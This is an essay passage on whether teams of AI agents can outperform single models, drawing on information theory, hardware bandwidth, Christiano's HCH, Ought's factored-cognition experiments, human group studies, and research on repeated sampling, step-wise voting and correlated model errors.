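### Can a message contain more than its source?

A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to put every team at a disadvantage. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z can't contain more information about X than Y does. For example, a newspaper report based only on a witness's statement can't contain more information about the crime than the statement does. In symbols, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

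*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies this to AI teams. Let X be the correct answer, Y everything a single model could read, and Z the messages a team would extract from Y. Z can lose information about X but can't add any. A single model with access to Y could write the same messages and then do whatever the receiving component would have done, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's. This is a formal version of what Kim and colleagues call the coordination tax.

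By contrast, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* that a team with unlimited bandwidth can copy any single agent, because each component can forward everything it has read. If models used information perfectly, a team working from the same material could at best equal a single agent, and only if its messages left out nothing that mattered.

Real models fall far short of perfect use of the information they receive. The data processing inequality limits the information in a message but does not account for the effort of extracting it. Suppose a component receives a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes. The number fully determines its factors, so a message stating them adds no information in the inequality's sense, but the receiver may have no practical way to find them on its own. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*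 (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) defines information relative to what a limited observer can do with it. Computation can create this kind of information, so the inequality does not apply to it.

A summary can therefore help a model that gets lost in long texts. In an experiment in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a small model saw only part of the material and had to choose the next step in tasks about computer code. It was right 63.3 per cent of the time without help, 77.5 per cent with a short message from a larger model, and 29.4 per cent with the full material, although the full material contained everything that any summary of it could.

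That gain is weaker support for collectives of weak models than it first appears, because the helpful message came from a larger, stronger model. A message from a model of the same size lowered accuracy to 56.5 per cent, below the result with no message. On a test of using software tools, where the small model already did well, even the larger model's messages reduced its accuracy from 88.9 to 65.3 per cent. Xie and colleagues also prove that a limited receiver can solve a task perfectly from the original yet do little better than guess from a shorter message that contains everything relevant.

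To find the point at which a team overtakes a single agent, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that the models read. The team and the single agent each had a budget of 1,000 tokens for reasoning. The single agent was ahead when 30 per cent of the text was masked, but a team working in sequence did better when 70 per cent was masked. The effect was even clearer when words were replaced with random ones. When irrelevant sentences were added, the single agent kept its lead. The exception to the inequality is therefore real, but in these tests it helped a team only when the text was badly damaged.

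Yu and colleagues define the gain from a message as the amount of context it removes minus *β* times the relevant information it loses. They treat *β* as higher for more capable models, which cope better with clutter and make better use of details. On this account, the same message becomes less useful as the models improve, and a team that helps a weak model may hold back a stronger one.

The argument from the inequality also assumes that the single model can read all of Y. It can't when Y is as long as the billing program, and it may have to summarise more often than a team. In OrchBench's simulation, agents with context windows of 16,000 tokens did better as a team, because a single agent had to compress its notes repeatedly. A larger window reduces the team's advantage.

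### Links between chips and between sites

A single large model does not fit on one chip, so it is itself a collection of parts that exchange messages. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 80 layers of calculation and uses vectors of 8,192 numbers. A common way to run such a model on eight chips is to give each chip a share of every layer. The chips must then combine their partial results twice per layer, or 160 times per token. Each result is a 16-kilobyte vector, so one token requires at least 2.6 megabytes of internal traffic, although the token itself carries only about two bytes.

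Delay is as important as the volume of data. If each exchange between chips takes five microseconds, the 160 exchanges needed for each token take less than a millisecond. If the chips were in different cities and each exchange took ten milliseconds, the same exchanges would take 1.6 seconds.

Hardware makers therefore put very fast links between neighbouring chips. Nvidia specifies 1.8 terabytes a second in each direction for each of its Rubin chips within a rack of 72. The links in the previous generation, Blackwell, are half as fast. Between racks, each Rubin chip has a network connection of 0.2 terabytes a second in each direction, about a ninth of the speed within a rack.

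Agents that exchange text need little bandwidth. A gigabit internet connection carries 125 megabytes a second, and an agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 400 bytes in that time, so one connection could carry the output of some 300,000 agents. The agents can run on different continents, since a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters when an agent takes minutes to write its report.

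Sharing internal states requires far more bandwidth than sharing text. For a model with Llama 3 70B's design, the stored working state for 200,000 tokens of text is about 65 gigabytes. A network link between racks could send it in a third of a second, while a gigabit connection would need almost nine minutes. The gigabit connection could send the text itself in less than a hundredth of a second, but the receiving model would then have to repeat the processing.

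Training a network across distant sites used to require very fast links as well. In conventional training, several copies of a model learn from different data and combine their corrections after every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) at 16 bits each, the corrections total 140 gigabytes. Sending them once over a gigabit connection would take almost 19 minutes, and training takes many thousands of steps.

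Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication" training). Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes. In their tests, eight copies matched conventional training with 500 times less communication, though the largest model had only 400 million parameters. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. In 2025, DeepMind researchers found that dividing the training among more copies reduces quality somewhat, but that this effect shrinks as the model grows. All these models were much smaller than the largest commercial ones.

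DiLoCo reduces communication only between complete copies of a model, so each site still needs enough closely connected chips to hold and run its own copy. The method lets scattered copies train together, but it does not let a thousand small computers in different cities jointly run one large model at a useful speed.

Each level of integration thus has its own size limit. The table's figures for text assume context windows of 200,000 tokens and reports of 1,000 tokens.

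| How the parts work together | What limits the size | Rough limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers, counted by a program | Shared errors | Any number can join, but with an error correlation of 0.2 they are never worth more than five independent components |
| Orchestrators with workers | Context windows and repeated summaries | 200 workers with one layer of orchestrators, 40,000 with two, 8 million with three |
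| Every component reads every other | Each component's context window | About 200, or fewer if they need room to reason |
| Shared internal states | Compatible models and link speed | About one data centre, if the exchanges are large and frequent |
| One trained network in use | Delay between chips | One rack, or a group of nearby racks |

Whether greater size can make up for looser integration, as Bostrom suggests, therefore depends on the task. A tree of a million workers can search a million places for a fact and pass it up through three layers almost intact. But if the answer depends on how thousands of ordinary-looking facts fit together, adding workers means the summaries must leave out more, while a single model that can read and use all those facts at once needs no summaries.

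## Thought experiments, and what groups of people show

Groups are limited in what they can share, and it is also unclear whether they can have ideas that none of their members could have had alone. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described in some detail how this might work, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, doubts that it can. Neither has a proof, but experiments on people give some evidence, because people can also be given only a few minutes each or only a small part of a problem.

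### A person who can consult copies of themselves

Christiano (2016), in *Capability amplification*, asks how to turn a weak system into a better one by using it many times. The result may be extremely slow and expensive, as long as its answers are better. In his example, a person asks whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and the weak system can't answer. But it can explain that people measure solubility by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. When asked about a litre of water, it gives 360 grams for salt and two kilograms for sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

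A related thought experiment, HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), replaces the weak system with copies of the person. In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano imagines a man, Hugh, who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

Suppose Hugh asks one copy of himself about salt and another about sugar, and the second copy doesn't remember the figure. That copy can ask another what share of a saturated sugar solution is sugar, and is told about two thirds. He can then ask a different copy how much sugar that means for each kilogram of water, and is told two kilograms. He passes "two kilograms" up to the first Hugh, who never sees how he got it. The process ends only if each copy asks easier questions than the one he received. If Hugh just forwards his question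 unchanged, he starts an endless chain in which nobody works on it.

Christiano considered how much such a system could achieve with ten levels, if each person thinks for one day and can ask ten questions of the level below. He guessed that this was "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Ten levels contain about 1.1 billion copies, who together do three million years of work, as much as a field with 10,000 full-time researchers would do in 300 years.

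HCH is a tree of orchestrators, so it has the problem of repeated summaries. Christiano's remedy is to let messages contain pointers to other copies or to stored files, so that a reader can ask for more than the summary. This would help with the billing program from the first section if somebody near the top thinks to ask about time limits.

Christiano also described the case that worries him most, in which people who have never encountered calculus must write a good textbook on general relativity, with one day each. A day may be too short for any of them to understand the theory, in which case the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would still have to write correct sentences about it. If no way of organising them works, the case is an example of what he calls an obstruction, a level of ability that no combination of weaker systems can reach. He doesn't claim to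 know whether any way would work.

### Services, copies and societies

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could exceed human ability in every field without any single superhuman mind. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, many specialised systems each perform a task. Some of them develop new systems, so the collection can add abilities it lacks.

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, considers many copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as people can. Ngo points out that no single human was clever enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees, and that it took millions of humans acting together after a long period of cultural evolution. He also expects a collective to reorganise itself more easily than a single network can, since people find it much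 easier to change how they coordinate than how their brains work.

But Ngo doesn't think organisation can fully substitute for individual ability. He thinks doubling the size of one person's brain would add far more intelligence than bringing in a second person, because evolution would have shaped the parts of the larger brain to work closely together. Training does the same for the parts of a single network. By this reasoning, a collective needs considerably more than twice the components to match a network twice the size.

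Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make the boldest case for organisation. They argue that every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new kind of social unit, not from better individual brains. Language let people build on knowledge they had not worked out themselves. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, but the system still worked. They conclude that AI will become more powerful through richer societies of agents, and that the idea of a single colossal mind is almost certainly wrong.

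Writing and bureaucracy are good examples because they appeared without any known change in the human brain. The earlier history is much less clear. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', and no chimpanzee community has developed writing, however many generations it has had. Evans and colleagues also cite research suggesting that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. That research compared group size with the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. If it is right, larger groups went together with better individual brains, which is hardly evidence that a group can do without better brains. The research may also be wrong, since Alex DeCasien and colleagues found in 2017 that diet predicts primates' brain size better than group size does.

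Evans and colleagues also offer evidence from AI. Some of them had earlier found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 conduct something like a debate between several viewpoints in their reasoning, and that strengthening these debates makes the models more accurate. But a single network produces the whole debate, so the finding is at least as much evidence for a single agent that argues with itself as for a team.

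### Whether insight survives being cut into pieces

Bostrom suspects that some problems are beyond any number of ordinary minds. These problems would have many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that anyone could check separately. Solving them might also require new concepts too deep for any member of the group to discover or use.

Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Christiano's proposal in 2018. He imagined copies of a person who knows only arithmetic but could learn algebra in a day, each of whom exists for only one day. He asked how they would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on second derivatives. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for somebody without calculus to use it in a design. He was not even sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would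 ever invent the wheel, however many of them there were.

Yudkowsky saw one way around this problem. The copies could act as the parts of a computer and blindly run a program that does understand the subject. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following written rules. Yudkowsky thought this would defeat Christiano's purpose. Christiano wants the whole system to inherit the good intentions of the people in it, and they can't apply their intentions to something they don't understand.

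If the question is only what the group can do, running a program without understanding it counts as success. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the previous section needs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions to produce a token. If all eight billion people on Earth did one of these every second, and passing the results around took no time, they could produce a token about every 18 seconds. None of them would need to know what the text was about. But they would first need the model's parameters, and the training that found those took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take humanity 25 million years at the same rate. A huge group of simple components can therefore run an intelligent program it is given far more easily than it can find one. Yudkowsky's doubt is about whether such a group could find the program.

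Christiano agreed that a system of copies can't do better than one person who thinks for as long as necessary, but he expected that people, even with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers. He also thought that such systems could do things that seemed to him harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. In his view, he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about how far thinking can be split up, and he hoped to settle this by finding and trying simple tasks on which they expected different results.

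His first reply assumes that many short periods of thought can add up to a long one. This requires each person to pass on their understanding of the problem as well as a list of results, and experiments can test whether people can do that.

### Ought's experiments

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran such tests on people. It called the idea factored cognition: solving a hard problem through small tasks that people can do without knowing the rest of the problem. Ought (2018) describes two web apps for doing this. Mosaic imposes a tree of questions and answers like Christiano's, while Relay lets participants find their own way to divide the work.

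Relay is a game that gives a series of players ten minutes each to work on a puzzle. The idea came from the programmer Buck Shlegeris (2017), who picked a mathematical programming puzzle that he was 75 per cent confident of solving in five hours but expected to make little progress on in ten minutes. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, reports on 103 volunteer programmers who played the game in late 2018. The first player received a puzzle from the website Project Euler, and each later player received the notes and code that the previous players had left.

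The players started 40 problems and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and so could have solved at least 32 in the 48 hours the players spent in total. These totals make the relay look worse than it was, because 15 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer and so had little chance of success. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and they note that experienced players might have developed better strategies. They conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than people working alone.

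Players in the relays could carry out pieces of the work quite well once somebody had defined them, but defining the pieces, and finding mistakes that involved several of them, required an understanding of the whole. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked on one problem for almost seven hours in total. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code contained a mistake, and ten minutes was too short for a player to understand a program of that size and find it. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes needing all ten minutes to read it. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

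Ought's next experiment (2020) divided the work much more strictly. It tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review. An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound.

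With the claim alone, the judges did no better than chance. With a two-level argument, the system classified 69 per cent of 49 claims correctly, rejecting 24 of the 25 false claims but accepting only 10 of the 24 true ones. This figure overstates the system's accuracy, because the researchers chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results, and other reasonable rules gave between 55 and 67 per cent. Each review with a two-level argument required about 32 judgements, although one person could answer the question by reading a single page.

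One of the false claims was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. The evidence for their age was scattered over the whole review, so no short quotation could correct the claim. In another kind of failure, a critic showed that a film was good by describing its scenes for a whole paragraph, without saying so in any single sentence. These cases fit Bostrom's description of problems that are hard to divide, although the text was only a page long and the question was easy for anyone who had read it.

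Ought identified other causes that better methods might remove. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, many steps were still too complicated, and the critics could use only quotations, so they could not point out missing evidence. The researchers hoped that larger trees would improve the results, but they could not tell from this data whether two levels were better than one. The experiments made slow progress on Christiano's question partly because any failure could have been due to the problems, the people, the software, or the idea itself.

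### Kasparov versus the World

The result of one chess game is much more favourable. In 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov played one game against anyone who wanted to vote on the internet. According to Microsoft (1999), which hosted the match, more than 58,000 people voted at least once. They had 24 hours for each move, and the move with the most votes was played. Four teenage chess stars, all much weaker than Kasparov, each recommended a move. The voters still lasted four months and 62 moves before resigning.

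Kasparov said he had put more energy into this game than into any other and often couldn't tell who was winning. Michael Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World* that in an earlier game of the same kind, the former champion Anatoly Karpov crushed a World team that had no comparable way of coordinating.

Nielsen attributes the difference largely to Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, who was 15 at the time. She read the public forum, corresponded with strong players, and maintained an analysis tree, a public record of possible moves with the best replies to each. Everyone could see from the tree which ideas had failed and where more work would be useful. From move 10 to move 50, the World always played the move she recommended. Krush acted as an orchestrator with a shared memory, and she did this better than stronger players who ignored the forum.

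Accounts differ on how much the crowd contributed. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that 90 to 95 per cent of the voters saw only the advisers' recommendations, and that the forum had a core of 10 to 20 regular analysts. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay argued that the average voter was irrelevant and that Krush and a few grandmasters had played the game. He would have bet on three strong grandmasters analysing together to beat Kasparov at one move a day. Krush maintained that she had received useful ideas from many people. Both accounts are compatible with a fairly small group of experts doing most of the analysis and a larger group occasionally supplying ideas they had missed.

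Voting worked well as long as the mistakes were scattered. On one move, 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves, but this did no harm because the sensible votes agreed. Trouble began at move 51, when a weaker move narrowly won and some people boasted of having voted many times. Another participant showed that one person could produce 5 per cent of the votes. On move 54, the World made a mistake that, according to Marko and Haworth, lost the game in theory, although Kasparov might still have failed to find the win. On move 58, the organisers sent Kasparov's latest move to Krush too late for her recommendation to appear on the site. Without it, the voters chose a move that the forum's analysts already knew would lose quickly.

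The slow pace also helped the World. A grandmaster's ability to calculate in his head matters less when everyone has a day to consult books, computers and each other, though Kasparov had computers and advisers too. A single game can't show how strong the team was. Still, the group clearly played far better than any of its official advisers probably would have under normal conditions.

In 2025 a World team of some 143,000 people did even better, holding Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, to a draw over six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). The game used a shuffled starting position, which makes memorised openings useless. This team also had advisers, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*. But by 2025 an ordinary phone could run a chess program much stronger than Carlsen, so the draw is weak evidence of what unaided people can do together.

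### Group size and Brooks's law

Psychologists have studied small groups under better-controlled conditions. In 2006 Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave students a code to break, in which each letter stood for a digit. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone. But groups of five did no better than groups of three, and pairs only matched the better of two individuals. The puzzle also suits groups, because anyone can check a proposed step by logic.

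Groups do much worse when each member knows something that the others don't. In one common type of experiment, a group has to choose the best of several job candidates. The facts that everyone has favour the wrong candidate, and the right choice becomes clear only if members combine the facts that each was given alone. The billing fault has the same structure. In 2012 Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies of this kind and found that these groups were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had all the facts. Members mostly discussed the facts they already shared.

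Researchers disagree about how much a group's performance depends on its organisation. Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in small groups in 2010 and found that some groups did consistently better across different tasks. A group's performance had little to do with the average or highest intelligence of its members, and more to do with how evenly they took turns speaking and how well they read each other's feelings. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tried to reproduce this in 2017, but found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. If they are right, choosing more intelligent members improves a group more reliably than changing how the members interact.

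Large groups also seem to do different kinds of work from small ones. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Small teams more often produced work that displaced earlier ideas, while large teams more often developed existing ones. This is a correlation, and small teams may choose riskier projects, but it doesn't support the hope that a large enough team will have the original idea that a small one missed.

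The best-known rule about team size comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He argued that newcomers need training from people who are already busy, that every additional person has to communicate with the others, and that some work can't be divided.

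Suppose five programmers have ten person-months of work left and would finish in two months. Their manager adds five more. During the first month the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original team's time, so the team completes 2.5 person-months and has 7.5 left. From then on all ten are productive, but the extra meetings and messages take up a third of everyone's time. The remaining work takes another 1.1 months, so the project finishes slightly later than without the newcomers.

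### What changes when the members are copies

Copies of an AI model would avoid part of Brooks's problem. A new copy of a running agent can start with everything the original has read and worked out, so nobody has to train it. If the five programmers were such agents, and adding five copies took up only the third of everyone's time that goes to coordination, the ten would finish in 1.5 months instead of two. They would finish in one month if coordination took no time.

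Ought's relay also probably makes splitting work look harder than it would be for AI. A person takes about 20 minutes to read a ten-page document of 5,000 words, which is twice the length of a player's turn. For a model, the document is fewer than 7,000 tokens, or about 3 per cent of a 200,000-token context window. A model could read it in seconds and have nearly all of its window left for the problem. It would face the same difficulty if the notes were long enough to fill the window.

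Copies have no careers to protect and no rank to compete for, so they might not slack off. But groups also lose output through poor coordination. In a 1979 experiment by Bibb Latané and colleagues, people shouting in groups of six reached only 36 per cent of their combined capacity. People who shouted alone but believed that five others were shouting with them reached 74 per cent of their individual capacity. Reduced effort therefore explained less than half of the loss, and the rest came from coordination problems, such as people not shouting at exactly the same moment. Copies making a full effort would still have these problems. The job-candidate experiments support this, because their participants had nothing to gain from keeping facts to themselves and still failed to combine them.

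Human groups also have an advantage over copies of one model because their members differ. The forty-one programmers in the relay all overlooked the faulty line, but each might have done so for a different reason, and one of them might have found it with a few more minutes. Forty-one copies of a model may all misread it in the same way. Krush could use strangers' ideas that had not occurred to her or the other advisers, whereas a model that consults its own copies gets variations on what it already knows. Mixing different models helps only partly, as Kohli's estimate for nine of them suggests.

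In a system as large as Christiano's ten-level tree, shared weaknesses could do more damage than in any human organisation. If one copy in a million produces an argument that is wrong but very persuasive, a tree of 1.1 billion copies contains about 1,100 such arguments. Each argument has to convince the copy above it, and then the next one up. In a company, one of those readers may be a sceptic who has heard the argument before. In HCH every reader is a copy of Hugh, so an argument that fools one of them is likely to fool the rest.

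## Experiments with independent copies: repeated attempts, voting and step-by-step checking

The simplest AI collective is a single model that attempts the same problem many times, without seeing its other attempts. Such groups are easier to study than Ought's volunteers because ten thousand attempts take only computing time. Their success depends on coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt gets right, and selection, the ability to pick out a correct attempt. A group with high coverage but poor selection often produces a correct answer but submits a wrong one.

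### Many attempts and a good test

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. One benchmark they used was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from open-source software, in which a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it produced at least one passing fix for 56 per cent. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43 per cent, from a system that combined two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

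In most of Brown and colleagues' tests, coverage *c* after *k* attempts roughly followed the formula *c* = exp(*ak*^*b*), where *a* and *b* are negative numbers that depend on the model and the test. Fitting this formula to the SWE-bench results for one and 250 attempts gives a coverage of 27 per cent for five attempts, slightly below the 30 per cent they measured. If the trend continued, 2,500 attempts would reach about 70 per cent, which is 14 percentage points more than 250 attempts for ten times the computation.

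Repeated attempts with a weaker model can still cost less than a single attempt with a stronger one. Five attempts by DeepSeek's model at every bug cost about $11 in total, while single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same software tools cost $51 and fixed only 27 per cent. In a comparison at equal inference compute, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had higher coverage than one with 70 billion on two sets of mathematics problems and one of formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always better on competitive programming. Repeated attempts did not help the Pythia models, which had seen little code in training and solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

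Selection worked much less well where no automatic test existed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answers by majority vote and with reward models, models trained to score answers. The best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent with a hundred times the computation. Some of the coverage was probably luck, since the check covered only the final answer, which is often a small whole number. Even Pythia-160M, which solved 0.27 per cent of the problems in one attempt, reached 57 per cent coverage with 10,000.

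### When wrong answers pass

The SWE-bench result depends on using the same tests to pick out successful fixes and to grade them. A programmer with a new bug often has no test for it yet, and so can't pick out a successful fix this way.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), took short programming exercises that came with a few tests, accepted any model-written program that passed them, and then graded the accepted programs on a much larger set of tests. A wrong program that passes the first tests is a false positive. One exercise was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the first tests contained no decimals.

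Suppose a weak model writes a correct program in 60 per cent of its attempts at the easier half of its tasks and 1 per cent of its attempts at the harder half. It retries each task until a program passes the tests, which accept every correct program and 5 per cent of incorrect ones.

On an easier task, 62 per cent of attempts pass (60 right and 2 wrong), so an accepted program is right 97 per cent of the time. On a harder task, about 6 per cent pass (1 right and about 5 wrong), so an accepted program is right 17 per cent of the time. With unlimited attempts, every task ends with an accepted program, and 57 per cent of those programs are right, compared with 30.5 per cent for a single attempt. A stronger model that is right 60 per cent of the time on its first attempt would still do better, however many attempts the weaker model makes.

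Extra attempts also make the accepted programs less trustworthy. After one attempt, 10 per cent of the accepted programs are wrong, most of them on harder tasks. With unlimited attempts this rises to 43 per cent, because the easier tasks are soon finished and only the harder ones still produce new passes. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy in this example is to stop after two attempts, and making ten does more harm than good.

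Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. The worse a model did on single attempts, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. The weaker models' accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of computation could bring these models up to GPT-4o's accuracy. When the harm of a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in that experiment.

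Much of the effect came from exercises with especially poor tests, so better tests would raise this ceiling. A proof checker, which accepts no false proofs, removes it. However, people wrote the tests in these experiments, and those tests never rejected a correct program. Tests that a model writes for itself may well be worse.

### A million steps without a mistake

A component that makes an error on 1 per cent of steps completes 100 steps correctly only 37 per cent of the time, so repeating whole attempts is no use on a very long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied von Neumann's remedy, a vote at every step, to a language model in a system called MAKER.

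Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments by other researchers, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with five or six disks, which need at most 63 moves, but failed almost completely as the number of disks grew.

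MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The model receives the rules, the current position, the previous move and a short strategy that works throughout the puzzle: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that does not involve that disk. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and a program passes the position to the next call. Each call handles only one move, so the model's input never grows.

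Several copies answer each step independently until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. The right answer then wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three, about one step in a million goes wrong, so the system would finish the whole puzzle without a mistake only 34 per cent of the time. A lead of four raises this to 99 per cent and takes slightly more than four votes per step on average.

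As with simple majority votes, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*. In this example, a task 100 times as long needs a lead of five instead of four and costs about 125 times as much. Splitting the task into longer pieces is far more expensive. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, the cost would be more than 10,000 times as high, because a call would almost never get all 1,000 right and the votes would hardly ever match.

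Before counting votes, Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any reply that had the wrong format or exceeded 750 tokens, because a long reply to such a simple step was usually a sign of confused reasoning. About one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. Long replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it mattered more for steps on which several copies failed together. Without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

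MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in long reasoning. Larger reasoning models made mistakes at comparable rates and cost more. MAKER required a lead of three votes for each move and completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One move took 18 votes because some copies read a list of disks in the wrong order and mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

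This result meets the strictest standard in the first section, since one long attempt by the same model would have had practically no chance of success. However, the comparison leaves out a much easier solution, because a model allowed to write and run code can solve the puzzle with a few lines. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to study execution rather than insight.

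The researchers supplied the key insight in the prompt, which gave the system a strategy that reduces the puzzle to a million simple steps of the same kind. The system therefore never had to find a way to divide the problem. In a smaller experiment, it had to work out how to divide multiplication problems. Some components proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler parts, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts or combined the results. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95 per cent of products of two six-digit numbers. But textbooks explain how to break up a long multiplication, so this is only weak evidence about problems that nobody knows how to divide.

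### Different models, similar mistakes

Errors in MAKER were nearly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, gpt-4.1-mini never failed on the same step in both runs. The steps were so easy that most errors were probably random slips. Harder questions are more likely to expose gaps in knowledge, and because every copy of a model shares those gaps, the copies tend to make the same errors. An obvious remedy is to use different models.

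Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different models are by comparing the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

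Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often when they were wrong. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed. Combining more accurate models therefore provides less of the diversity that voting relies on.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Both sets of questions also come from MMLU, an exam for language models with so many mistakes that other researchers published a corrected version. When the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error.

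Shared mistakes also weaken any verifier that is a model. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself because it gave them no credit on questions it had got wrong. A collective that checks answers with another model instead of a test suite is therefore likely to have a high false-positive rate on mistakes that many models share.

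### Mixing models and choosing among them

In a mixture of agents, a separate model, the aggregator, combines independent answers into one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that using more models improved results, and that answers from different models worked better than repeated answers from a single model.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, reached the opposite conclusion when they used the best model for the repeated answers. Their main test, AlpacaEval 2.0, measures how often a judge model prefers an answer over GPT-4's, with a correction for length. The best of their six models scored 53.1 alone, and the others scored between 25 and 44. A mixture of all six scored 59.1, but six answers from the best model scored 65.7 when combined by the same aggregator.

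Mixing models makes the answers more diverse but usually lowers their average quality. Li and colleagues varied diversity and quality in tests of general knowledge, code and mathematics. Increasing either one while holding the other constant improved the combined result, but quality had the larger effect in all three subjects. Mixing did not always help, even when the models were equally good. On general knowledge, two models each scored about 66 per cent alone. Combining six answers from one gave 71.3 per cent, six from the other gave 69.0, and three from each gave 70.7.

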